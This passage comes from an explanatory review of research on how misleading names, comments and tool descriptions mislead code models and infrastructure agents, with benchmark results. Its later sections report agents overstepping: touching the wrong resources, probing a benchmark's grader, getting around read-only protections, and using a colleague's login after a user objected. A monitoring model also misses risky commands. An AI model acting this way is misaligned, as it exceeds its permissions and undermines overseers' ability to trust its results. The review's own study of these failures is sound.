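For the last three models, removing the names made almost no difference, but with false names they chose the wrong description about a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo did little better than chance. False names may have done much more harm here than in output prediction because a model can choose between descriptions just by matching words, but has to follow the code at least roughly to predict its output.

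The researchers also had models finish partly written functions. One function calculated how far numbers lie from their average, and the model could see its first line, which computed that average. When the researchers replaced the function's names with ones from a function called `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers. This is only one example, but it is closer to an agent's mistake than a wrong summary is, because the model produced code that would run and do the wrong thing.

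Shen and colleagues replaced a single name in each program and found that summaries degraded most when it was the function's name, even though that name usually appeared only once. This matters for infrastructure because an agent often has little more than the function name to indicate what an API operation does.

*The Larger they are, the Harder they Fail* (Miceli Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, tested models on Python code that swaps the names of built-in functions. For example, the first line of a program can exchange `len`, which counts the items in a list, with `print`, which displays text, so that later lines must call `print` to count. Models failed to write correct code after such swaps, and some larger models were more confident in their wrong answers than smaller ones. Larger models have presumably seen the usual meaning of `len` more often, which is a disadvantage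 in this test. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it predates models that reason at length before answering.

### False comments, and warnings about them

Comments are notes that programmers write for human readers and the computer ignores. Like names, they can go out of date. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 output-prediction questions, sometimes adding false comments to the code. It also tested renaming, but only with meaningless placeholders, so it measures the effect of false comments but not of false names.

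On the LiveCodeBench programs, placeholders lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on average when models answered immediately. False comments lowered it by 16.0 points, and false messages in `print` statements, which don't affect the program's result, lowered it by 15.0 points.

One remedy is to warn the model that comments or names may be misleading. Lam and colleagues told three models to ignore comments and anything else that wasn't code. This raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy only from 39.7% to 41.8% when it answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step, the same instruction raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below the 92.1% it scored on the code without false comments. Shen and colleagues told models that names might be wrong and had them substitute neutral placeholders before answering, which also recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

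Telling an agent in its instructions that names may be out of date would therefore probably help somewhat, especially if the agent reasons before it acts, but it would not be a reliable safeguard.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Even Shen and colleagues, who published in September 2026, used models from 2024 and earlier. Results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are better but uneven.

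Lam and colleagues tested three reasoning models. On the contest programs, false comments lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 2.7 points, compared with 28.0 for DeepSeek-V3 answering immediately. Comments that gave a plausible but incorrect hint about the result lowered o3-mini's score, at its high reasoning setting, from 100% to 71.6%. With the same hints, DeepSeek-R1 lost less than a point but needed nearly three times as much reasoning. The third model, QwQ-32B, usually coped too, but in four of 479 tasks it kept doubting its own correct answer. One of those runs ended with the model writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

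Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested how accurately models from late 2025 predicted the outputs of short Python programs, with and without the original names. The replacements were common names taken at random from other projects, so they would usually be irrelevant but not deliberately false. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, while GPT-5.2's fell from the same level to 75.8%.

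GPT-5.2 did almost as badly when the researchers left the names alone, so its low score with changed names is not strong evidence that it depends heavily on them. Its accuracy fell to 76.4% when they rearranged the code without changing what it did, and to 79.6% when they changed only the inputs. A model that had partly memorized the published questions would show this pattern. The researchers also used each company's default settings, which may have lowered GPT-5.2's scores by limiting how much it reasoned, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano fell only from 97.2% to 93.9%.

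*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database. It reports that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately scrambled code. The model may have understood the code correctly and kept the names anyway, but the next person to read its version will still see the wrong names.

The effect of renaming seems to have shrunk for models that reason step by step about short programs. Gemini 3 Pro's result is the best evidence, but that test used random names, so it doesn't show that the model would not be misled by a name chosen to suggest the wrong behavior.

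### How people cope with the same changes

Names also mislead people, so a model's mistakes should be compared with those people make. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six real Java functions did. For each function, some developers saw the original variable names. The others first saw single letters in place of the names, and the researchers gradually revealed the real ones.

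The original names clearly helped with three functions. Developers who had these names took 2 to 7 minutes to understand a function that searched for pieces of text, while those who began with letters in place of the names took 12.5 to 22 minutes.

For two other functions, developers did worse with the original names. One function replaced individual characters in a text, and its variables included `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Three of the four developers who saw these names were quick to assume that it replaced one whole phrase with another, and two of them never corrected the mistake. Everyone who began with letters got the right answer. In the other function, a variable called `targetSting` (a misspelling of "string", meaning a piece of text) actually held a number. One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another answered wrongly, while everyone who began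 with letters succeeded in about the same time.

The researchers took these functions from popular, well-maintained libraries without selecting for bad names, and noticed the problem only during the experiment. Nine developers are too few to estimate how common such names are, but two of the six functions had harmful names, which suggests that they are not rare.

A sixth function called an obscure system operation. All the developers who started with letters in place of names read the operation's documentation, and none of those who started with the original names did. Skipping it did no harm here because the names were accurate enough. But the same habit would be risky with a setting like `delete_protection`, whose name seems to make the documentation unnecessary.

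*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment. Both groups predicted the outputs of the same 20 short functions. The strongest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 64.2% of the time with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. The students' overall scores were almost the same with meaningless names (38.7%) and misleading ones (38.0%). The most experienced students did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with meaningless ones (44.0%), and no model showed this pattern.

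The researchers infer that experienced programmers rely less on names and more on the code's structure. That is plausible, since an absurd name might prompt an experienced reader to slow down. But the 55.6% seems to come from only about 27 answers, and the "experts" were undergraduates who rated their own experience. The comparison also provides no evidence about large models, which are far more accurate than the students were at this sort of task.

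### From program code to live systems

In nearly all of these experiments, the model could see the evidence that the name was false. For example, it could find out what `largest` does by reading one line. An agent that calls Railway's `volumeDelete` can see the operation's name, perhaps a description, and afterwards a result, but it can't see the code that carries out the deletion, which is on Railway's machines.

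Names should therefore matter more on live systems, and Shen and colleagues have some indirect evidence that they do. They asked models what type of data a variable held, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the surrounding code determined the answer. False names changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, and one model was slightly more accurate with them. So names had little influence when the answer was easy to find in the code.

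The researchers also examined functions that a program used but whose code the model could not see, much like an API that an agent calls. When they moved the names of these functions away from where the program used them, all four models did somewhat worse. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at matching programs with descriptions fell from 79.3% to 75.5%, after allowing for the extra code this required. The models were evidently using the names. But the researchers didn't replace the names with false ones, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a false API name would mislead an agent.

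These percentages can't be used as failure rates for infrastructure agents. The experiments changed most or all of the names in a program, while a real system may have one wrong name among many good ones. The accurate names around it could expose the error, or they could make the agent more likely to trust it. The false names also differ in plausibility, since `even_odd_count` is absurd on a function that computes an average, but `orders-staging-2` looks normal beside `orders-staging`. A wrong prediction in a test also has no consequences, so the model has no particular reason to be careful.

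An agent can also try things, which a model answering a single question cannot. It could call `largest` on three numbers, see 12 and stop trusting the name. Agents do sometimes investigate. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes an agent that noticed that some code looked deliberately scrambled. It checked the project's history, found that the latest change had introduced the scrambling, and undid it before making its final changes.

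Agents can check whether a name is accurate, but checking uses up turns. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), coding agents spent much more of their effort exploring when researchers removed familiar cues from well-known projects, and they still fixed fewer problems. Agents also may not check even when they can. Across six coding agents in *NameTrap* (2026), variable names chosen to steer them toward insecure code succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones.

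Experimenting is also more dangerous on a live system. An agent could test whether `delete_protection` stops deletions through the API by attempting one, but this could destroy a database that someone needs. A careful agent would instead create an empty database, turn the setting on and try to delete that database. It could also run `check-config` on a spare server to see whether the command changes anything.

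Testing on a spare copy works for settings and commands because they should behave the same way there. It doesn't work for `db-old`, whose name is wrong because customers still use the database. An empty copy would have no customers, so deleting it wouldn't show the agent whether anyone uses the original.

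## Experiments with tools and settings that are poorly described

An agent that can't see a tool's code may still have a written description of the tool, which can correct a misleading name or fill in what the name leaves out. Researchers have removed these descriptions to see how agents perform without them, and have compared thousands of published descriptions with the code they describe. Most of the experiments use harmless tools, such as weather lookups and chess engines, so they measure whether an agent completes its task, not how much damage it does when it fails.

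### What an agent receives about a tool

Before an agent can use a tool, the harness gives the model the tool's name, a written description and a list of parameters, which are the values the agent has to supply. An invented tool from a hosting company might look like this:

```
name:         remove_volume
description:  Removes a volume from a service.
parameters:   volume_id (text, required)
```

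If a tool's description says only that it removes the storage with a given ID, a model can write a valid request but can't tell whether "removes" means detaching the storage or erasing it, whether the backups survive, or whether one ID covers several environments. Two more sentences of description could answer these questions. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) recommends that descriptions include a tool's side effects, and attributes some wrong calls to ambiguous names and uncertainty about what a tool can change.

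*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a name, documentation, parameters and executable code. The model chooses a call based on the name, documentation and parameters, but only the code determines what the call does.

### Learning a tool by using it

*OpaqueToolsBench* tests agents on poorly described tools. Hallinan and colleagues give two reasons a tool may be opaque. With "documentation opacity", the tool behaves predictably and someone could describe it accurately, but the description is missing or wrong. This often happens with old systems that only long-serving staff understand. With "intrinsic opacity", the tool is too complex for even its makers to describe fully. For example, nobody can predict how a search engine will rank every result. Infrastructure commands mostly suffer from documentation opacity, because the vendor can find out what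 they do, such as whether a deletion keeps the backups.

The tests take place in three environments:

| Environment | What the agent does | What the agent has to find out | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-Opaque | Handles simple requests, such as looking up the weather, with two to four functions | What the functions do or which values they need | 150 tasks |
| Chess | Picks a chess engine to choose each move | Which engine is strongest, or strongest at that stage of the game | 1,800 positions |
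| BrowseComp Domains | Answers difficult research questions with nine or ten search tools | Which documents each tool covers | 747 questions |

The tools have names like `function_1`, which are uninformative but not misleading. In one version of the BFCL tasks, agents received an accurate description of each function but no information about its parameters. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both scored zero, because they kept calling the functions without supplying any values.

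The researchers' method, ToolObserver, lets agents improve the descriptions themselves. The agent attempts a task with the descriptions it has. A second model, the editor, then reads the record of calls, results and errors and rewrites the descriptions, and the agent tries again. For example, if a call to `function_2` fails because the agent didn't specify a city, the editor can add that the function needs one. On the BFCL tasks, this repeats until the editor has nothing to change, up to a limit of ten rounds.

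The editor needs more evidence for chess and web research, so it studies many attempts in batches of ten. It also receives the correct answer or, in chess, a measure of how good the resulting position is. A final pass keeps only patterns that appear in several batches.

On the simple functions, ToolObserver raised the share of completed tasks from zero to 86% when agents had descriptions but no parameters. Agents with full documentation completed 95%. When agents had neither descriptions nor parameters, GPT-5 completed 80% of tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tests each tool separately before the task begins.

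The gains were smaller elsewhere. The table shows, as percentages, how often GPT-5 chose the best engine in chess and answered correctly in research.

| Test | Original descriptions | After ToolObserver | Accurate descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines for different stages of the game | 23.5 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Chess engines of different strengths | 24.9 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Nine specialized search tools | 18.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
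| The same nine plus a general one | 21.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

A single call to a simple function can reveal nearly everything about it, but a chess move that looks reasonable may lose the game much later. GPT-5 picked the strongest chess engine every time when the descriptions were accurate, so the difficulty was in learning which engine was strongest.

Some of the learned descriptions were wrong. One engine played strongly in the opening and made random legal moves for the rest of the game, yet ToolObserver recommended it for simplified positions, "especially endgames". ToolObserver also described the strongest engine as a solid defender and the weakest as good at finding decisive attacks, presenting a difference in quality as a difference in style. GPT-5 still chose better with the learned descriptions than without them, but someone who later read one of the wrong descriptions would have no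 way of knowing it was a bad guess.

### Where trial and error is safe

In the BFCL tests, Hallinan and colleagues told agents that were unsure about a tool to guess and try it, because "It is better to experiment than to fail to respond." That advice is sensible for a function that only calculates the area of a polygon. PocketOS's agent had instructions never to guess, and its mistake shows why a company might want that rule.

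Calling a tool like `remove_volume` to find out what it does may itself cause damage. On the hardest BFCL tasks, GPT-5 needed an average of 3.44 rounds of revision before the tool descriptions stopped changing. An agent that learned about deletion this way could delete a customer's volume in the first round, and the improved description would help only later agents.

Trying a tool is reasonably safe if it only reads data, if the agent uses a disposable copy, or if someone has confirmed that the change can be undone. The confirmation has to cover the exact interface the agent will use, because a dashboard and an API can handle deletions differently, as Railway's did.

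Even a safe trial can miss important effects of a tool. ToolObserver learns from what a tool returns, but some effects never appear there. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that also saves each city the user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service. An agent could call this tool many times without detecting either effect, because it would see only weather data.

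Other effects appear only under certain conditions. A hypothetical script named `compress-logs` also deletes logs older than 30 days, so a trial on a new server, where all the logs are recent, would delete nothing. The agent might then record that the script only compresses files and run it on a server with years of logs.

### Removing the documentation in stages

ToolObserver starts with almost no documentation and tries to rebuild it. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, instead started with complete documentation, which they had GPT-4 write for the APIs in 212 test cases. These cases involved 551 tools from ToolBench, a collection of real web APIs. They then removed the descriptions of the parameters, the descriptions of what each API does, or both. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

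| Model | Full | No parameter descriptions | No API descriptions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.5 | 62.1 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 63.8 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.1 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 58.3 |
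| InternLM2.5 7B | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 49.3 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 63.2 | 57.1 | 61.8 | 58.1 |

Removing all the documentation lowered the models' scores by 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points, or roughly 5 to 13 of the 212 tasks. Eight of the nine models did worse without parameter descriptions than without API descriptions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model can often infer an API's purpose from its parameters, but not the required parameter values from the purpose. The smaller differences may be noise, since Qwen2.5 72B did worse without parameter descriptions than with no documentation at all.

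These losses are surprisingly small compared with the zero scores in *OpaqueToolsBench*, probably because Xiong and colleagues left the names in place. They think the stronger models used the names of tools and parameters to fill the gaps, which works as long as the names are accurate. An agent given a false name and no documentation would have nothing to correct it. All of these models are also old now, and newer ones may fill such gaps better.

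An agent may still need documentation when it deletes things, despite the small losses. It could guess from the name `remove_volume` that the tool removes a volume, but not that the tool also deletes the backups. An agent that missed this would lose no points on a test that counts completed tasks, because it would have removed the volume as requested.

In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues inserted a mistaken tool call into the record of a task and had the agent continue from there. Most models recovered better from a call to the wrong tool than from a call with a wrong value. For InternLM2.5 7B, the wrong tool lowered task completion by 7.5 points and the wrong value lowered it by 23.3. For GPT-4o, the losses were 1.9 and 2.4 points.

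Calling the wrong tool presumably returns something irrelevant, while passing a wrong value can return a normal-looking answer to a different question. The researchers found that agents tended to trust such answers and carry on. The request that deleted PocketOS's database had the same problem. It was valid and named a real volume, so the agent could not have learned from a successful response that it was the wrong volume.

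### How often published descriptions are defective

Outside experiments, agents often get their tools from MCP servers like Railway's. Three studies from 2026 examined the descriptions on public servers.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, analyzed 10,831 servers. They counted 3,449 cases in which a description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 in which it didn't describe the result and 773 in which it left out side effects. The most common problem was a tool name that other tools also used (7,894 cases). Developers often choose generic names such as `read_file`, which are fine within one program but ambiguous to an agent connected to several servers.

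Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, found at least one defect in 97.1% of 856 tool descriptions and an unclear statement of purpose in 56%. The first figure counts omissions, such as unstated limitations, as defects, so it could easily include short, accurate descriptions.

Shi and colleagues asked a narrower question: whether a tool's description contradicts its code. They found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) on 2,214 servers written in Python. Another 11.3% of tools had no description. A language model made the comparisons. When the researchers checked samples of its verdicts by hand, 8 of 200 flagged tools had no mismatch, and 5 of 200 passed tools had one. The model passed far more tools than it flagged, so the true mismatch rate is probably somewhat higher than 9.93%.

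The most common mismatch, about 35% of the total, was a description that promised something the code didn't do. This usually wastes an agent's time. Undeclared side effects are more worrying on live systems. They made up about a quarter of the mismatches and affected roughly one tool in 40.

The mismatches also clustered, with about 8% of the servers accounting for 60% of them. An agent that finds one false description on a server therefore has good reason to doubt the others there. Wrong names probably cluster in a badly cloned environment too.

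When Hasan and colleagues had language models fill in everything missing from the descriptions, agents' success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. But the agents also took 67% more steps, and performance got worse in about one case in six. The extra steps may be worthwhile if the agent uses them to check something before a deletion, but this study didn't test that.

To measure which tool a model would choose, Wang and colleagues gathered ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group. GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten one for 72% of requests, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The result is weak evidence about whether agents did better work, because the servers in each group were equivalent.

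A clear description can even lead an agent to choose a worse tool. In the chess test with engines of different strengths, Play2Prompt generated a more specific description for the second-best engine than for the best one, and GPT-5 consistently chose the second-best.

### Repairing Kubernetes files with and without an explanation

Written explanations can also help a model correct a setting. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) gave six models Kubernetes configuration files with 13,495 known errors. At first the models received only the faulty file. The researchers then added the type of error, such as a missing network policy, and then a plain-language explanation of the problem. In a fourth version, a program also checked and corrected the files against the official Kubernetes schema, which defines the fields a file may contain. The table gives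 the percentage of errors corrected for four of the models.

| Model | Faulty file alone | Error type added | Explanation added | Schema checks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.38 | 89.90 | 90.62 | 98.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.38 | 87.54 | 88.74 | 98.50 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 14.40 | 87.60 | 89.06 | 97.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.65 | 83.66 | 86.14 | 98.02 |

GPT-5.4 corrected about twice as many errors when it was given an explanation as when it was given only the file. Naming the error type produced nearly all of the improvement, and the longer explanation added less than a point. The models may already have had information about what a network policy was for and only needed to be told that one was missing.

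Well over half of the improvement came from GPT-5.4 writing files that software could read, which had little to do with understanding the setting. When the model had only the faulty file, 30.5% of its attempts were too badly formed for software to read. This fell to 1.8% when it also knew the error type. It isn't obvious why knowing the error type would help a model write a readable file, so the comparison may exaggerate the value of the added information.

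The test was also easier than a real repair because someone had already found and correctly identified the error. A repair counted as successful if the file followed the schema and three scanning tools found nothing wrong with it. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the application will still work. One error in their list is the image tag `latest`, a misleading name because different machines may be running different versions under it. A model could pass the scans by replacing `latest` with any fixed version, including one that breaks the application.

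The paper's own explanations aren't always right. It recommends base64 encoding as a way to keep passwords confidential, but base64 only rewrites data in different characters, and anyone can reverse it with a single command. An agent that followed this advice would leave the password exposed while reporting that it had fixed the problem.

### Tools that resemble each other

Sometimes each description is accurate, but two tools look so similar that an agent calls the wrong one. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) had five models choose between similar tools from different providers. A matching name rarely led to the wrong choice if the description and parameters differed. Mistakes were most common when all three matched. In that case, some models asked the user which tool to use, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so most of the time.

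The models evidently did not rely on names alone. But descriptions can only help an agent tell two tools apart if the descriptions differ, and in a cloned environment they may not. A company might run the same MCP server code for staging and production, giving the tools on both servers identical names, descriptions and parameters. The agent would need to know which server each tool comes from to tell them apart. Anbiaee and colleagues argue that the software should verify the provider's identity instead of leaving the model to infer it.

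### What documentation can do

Documentation is most useful for facts that don't fit in a name, such as whether backups survive a deletion or which environments a command affects. But descriptions, like names, can go out of date as a system changes. Shi and colleagues list stale documentation among the causes of the mismatches they found. Samaya AI's *When Tool Documentation Falls Short* describes a data service that appears to provide live market prices but returns them an hour late. An agent that read the service's documentation carefully would still get the wrong price.

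A detailed description is easier to test than a name. If the documentation describes deleted volumes as recoverable for 48 hours, an agent can delete an empty volume and try to restore it. The name `remove_volume` contains no such specific claim to test. Reading the documentation before acting is therefore worthwhile, even though it may be wrong.

Comparing a tool's name with its description can also reveal errors in either one. In the study by Shi and colleagues, one tool was described as providing weather forecasts, but its function, `query_exchange_rates`, looked up currencies. An agent that saw both the name and the description could have noticed the conflict without reading any code. In this case, the name was correct. If a developer had instead copied an old weather tool and changed only the code, the comparison wouldn't have revealed the error, because the name and description would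 both be wrong in the same way.

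## Benchmarks in which agents do infrastructure work

Benchmarks published in 2026 test agents on infrastructure work, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back releases and repairing storage clusters. Researchers check what the agent changed, so they can count a wrong action as damage. This was rarely possible in the experiments with weather lookups and chess engines. The benchmarks provide evidence about how agents choose what to act on when unsure, and how often they look no further than a reassuring label, but they don't isolate the effect of a misleading name.

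### Vague instructions

UnderspecBench, which Ji and colleagues published in July 2026, contains 69 families of tasks based on documented incidents, known security flaws or the behavior of common tools. Each family has one correct action, such as rolling back a staging release. The researchers wrote a fully explicit instruction for each family and then made it vaguer or riskier in three ways:

| What varies | Levels | At one end | At the other end |
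|---|---|---|---|
| The intended action | 4 | The instruction states exactly what to do | It leaves out context and hints at a production system |
| The target | 4 | It names one object in full | It uses a phrase like "the stale config", which fits several objects |
| The stakes | 2 | A mistake would stay contained | A mistake would spread to a shared or production system |

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The versions of a task differ only in wording, with the same system, tools and correct action, so a difference in the agent's behavior must come from the wording or from chance.

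The agents worked in isolated containers, with nobody approving their commands. Git and ordinary file commands were real, while the researchers simulated heavier services such as Kubernetes. After each run, a program compared the system's state before and after, and checked the changes against two handwritten lists, one of objects the agent should change and one of objects it had to leave alone. A run was a "safe success" only if the agent took the correct action and did nothing else. An agent that acted without achieving a safe success had "overstepped", by touching the wrong object, using a broader or more destructive command than necessary, or both.

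Of the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the instruction named the target in full, compared with only 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Wrong-target actions rose from 9.6% to 75.1%, as mentioned earlier, and the share with excessive scope rose from 31.4% to 87.0%. Vagueness about the action itself had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can often work out what the user wants done if it knows which object they mean.

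Agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. The paper's abstract omits the qualification that these figures cover only those runs. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%, because agents often asked a question or stopped. The higher range is relevant to deciding whether to trust an action the agent has already taken, and the lower range to estimating how often similar requests would end in a mistake.

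Raising the stakes made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of the low-stakes runs and 64.0% of the high-stakes ones, and their actions were equally likely to be correct. This somewhat supports Railway's claim that agents don't respond to the difference between staging and production as people do. However, the benchmark conveyed the stakes only through the instruction, and the files and services were the same in both versions.

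Four of the five configurations used a small model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Codex-5.1-mini, and the fifth used DeepSeek-v4. The results may therefore not apply to the larger models that companies would be more likely to trust with production systems.

### Why asking would not catch a false name

An agent that isn't sure which object the user means can ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 38.3% of runs in one harness and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness made asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it.

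Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer. The researchers' explanation is that an agent looking at three possible branches has a specific question to ask, whereas high stakes don't indicate which fact is missing.

A misleading name can still identify a single resource. If a user asks an agent to delete `orders-staging-2` and only one database has that name, UnderspecBench would class the target as perfectly clear. The agent would have no obvious reason to ask whether customers were using the database. Ji and colleagues advise users to name the exact resource, which is good advice when names are accurate but could make a mistaken deletion more likely when they aren't, because it removes the ambiguity that might have led the agent to ask.

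UnderspecBench varied instructions but not names, so it can't measure how names affect agents' choices. Names probably did influence the agents' guesses when the target was vague. An agent asked to remove "the old one" might well choose a database called `db-old`. But the published results don't separate the influence of names from the influence of dates, file locations and other clues.

The rate at which agents exceeded the necessary scope also varied by type of system. It was 59.8% of runs on tasks involving deployments and network traffic, 77.2% on tasks involving infrastructure and monitoring, and between 14.4% and 37.6% on the other seven types. The researchers treat the 77.2% only as a trend because it rests on few tasks. Their explanation is that jobs such as silencing one development alert go through shared machinery, so the obvious way to change the small target the user names also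 affects other things. A token called `staging-deploy` that also works on production creates the same problem, except that its name is wrong.

### Repairs that look finished

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents full administrative access to real servers, virtual machines and containers, whereas the systems in UnderspecBench were partly simulated. The 12 tasks included restoring power to a machine, repairing a damaged storage array and recovering a database. *InfraBench* tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task and usually 30 minutes per attempt.

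The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, had an average score of 89.2% and completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%). The lowest average was 45.5%. The averages include partial credit, and in most tasks, checks that few agents passed count for more. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest might therefore score about 53% instead of 87.5%.

Agents were better at getting a service running than at making the repair last or cleaning up afterward. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it survived a restart or similar event, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up. Only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the last figure is weak evidence about infrastructure work in general.

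One of those tasks comes from a real incident at a university computing center. The center used Pelican, software that lets research institutions share data through a network of servers. A central registry records each server's cryptographic key. When the center rebuilt one server, its new key did not match the registry, so the network stopped sending it traffic.

To repair this, an agent had to update the registry's record to match the server's new key, restore the services that depended on it and close the incident. But the registry displayed a summary status of "approved". Some agents saw this status and didn't check the keys behind it, so the outdated record and the fault remained. The paper doesn't report how many attempts failed this way.

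The "approved" status may have been literally true, if someone had approved the server before the center rebuilt it. But the agents needed to know whether the registry trusted the server's current key, which the status didn't show. Comparing the key on the server with the key in the registry checks this directly. Administrators misread the accurate name `system:authenticated` in a similar way.

Even agents that repaired the trust problem usually left the incident marked as open. Only one of 54 checks for this marker passed. Agents can therefore create misleading labels as well as be misled by them, since the next engineer or agent may see the open incident and believe that a working system is still broken.

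*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can make a status accurate. Its 136 tasks involve writing or repairing the files that deploy an application, and seven models completed between 52.9% and 75.0% of them. In one task, an application's `/ready` address has to report success only while its product database is reachable. An agent could easily write a version that always reports success, which would make the name `/ready` false. When the researchers submitted an empty health check of this kind, it passed the benchmark's readiness stage but did not complete any task, because later stages tested what the application did.

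### Looking at a database can change it

InfraBench also provides a real case of an operation that sounds harmless but changes something. The task involves SQLite, a database system that stores its data in ordinary files, and the agent has to recover lost data. It can go wrong as follows:

1. SQLite has written recent changes to a separate file, the write-ahead log. It copies them into the main database file later, in a step called a checkpoint.
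2. The log contains information the agent needs for the recovery.
3. The agent opens the database to see what is in it.
4. Opening the database can trigger automatic checkpoint behavior, which removes that information from the log.
5. If the agent didn't copy the log beforehand, it may have destroyed the evidence it needed.

The remedy is to copy all the database's files first and then open only the copy. In 13 of the 18 configurations (72%), at least one of the three attempts got the order wrong. The share of all attempts that did so may be lower.

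The ordinary meaning of "open" probably explains part of this failure, because people expect to open something without changing it. But the paper doesn't report the agents' reasoning. A model that can explain how SQLite handles its log could still fail to copy the log before investigating.

The scores on this task are also less reliable than those on the other tasks. Gao and colleagues found 22 actions in which agents probed the benchmark's grading system, and 19 of them were on this task. Five configurations averaged a perfect score on the database recovery, but the researchers kept the results of agents that had probed the grader, so a high score isn't always evidence of a careful recovery.

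A language model that reviews commands can miss this kind of mistake too. Gao and colleagues had one check the agents' logs for dangerous actions, and it flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands. Of those flags, 22 were for the grading probes, three were for destructive file operations, such as deleting live data from a Cassandra database, and two were for turning off security protections. Three flags can't account for 13 configurations, so most of the risky database openings apparently went unflagged. Missing logs may explain some of the gap, since the researchers had them for only about four-fifths of the attempts. A reviewing model may also judge "open the database" to be harmless, as the agent did.

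Inspecting a damaged system can change it, so an agent that looks before acting needs to know that its method of inspection is read-only. Listing a folder to find a junction is safe, but opening a damaged database may not be.

### Agents that exceed the task

In the Pelican and SQLite tasks, agents tried to do what the user wanted but made mistakes. Agents also do things the user never requested. Benchmarks with invented scenarios are a poor way to measure how often this happens, because capable models may notice they are being tested and behave differently.

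Lim and Neo (2026) tried to avoid this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* by starting from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and had a language model continue it, playing both the user and the computer. The agent under test (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra or DeepSeek V4 Pro) took over from the original agent. Testing each of the three models in three situations across the 100 sessions gave 900 audits. None of the agents said outright that it was in a test.

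| Situation | What counted as exceeding the task | Cases per 100, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | The agent edits files | 6–31 |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's login is in a nearby file | The agent uses the colleague's login | 1–6 |
| The file that the agent needs to change is read-only | The agent gets around the protection | 87–94 |

The models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 for overeagerness on a scale from 1 to 10, and about 70% of audits received the lowest score. So serious overreach was uncommon, even in situations that invited it.

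Two of the rates in the table need adjustment. A person who checked ten of the question-only audits disagreed with the automated judge three times, always over edits to comments or documentation that didn't affect the program. The low figures for the colleague's login may understate how willing agents are to use it, because in some audits the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. DeepSeek V4 Pro found a colleague's login, wrote that switching accounts "might be risky", and switched anyway. When the simulated user objected, the model used the colleague's account again to undo its work.

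The judge's definition of overeagerness includes making unjustified assumptions without telling the user. But the scores combine such assumptions with every other kind of overreach, so the audits don't show how often an agent acted on a name without checking it.

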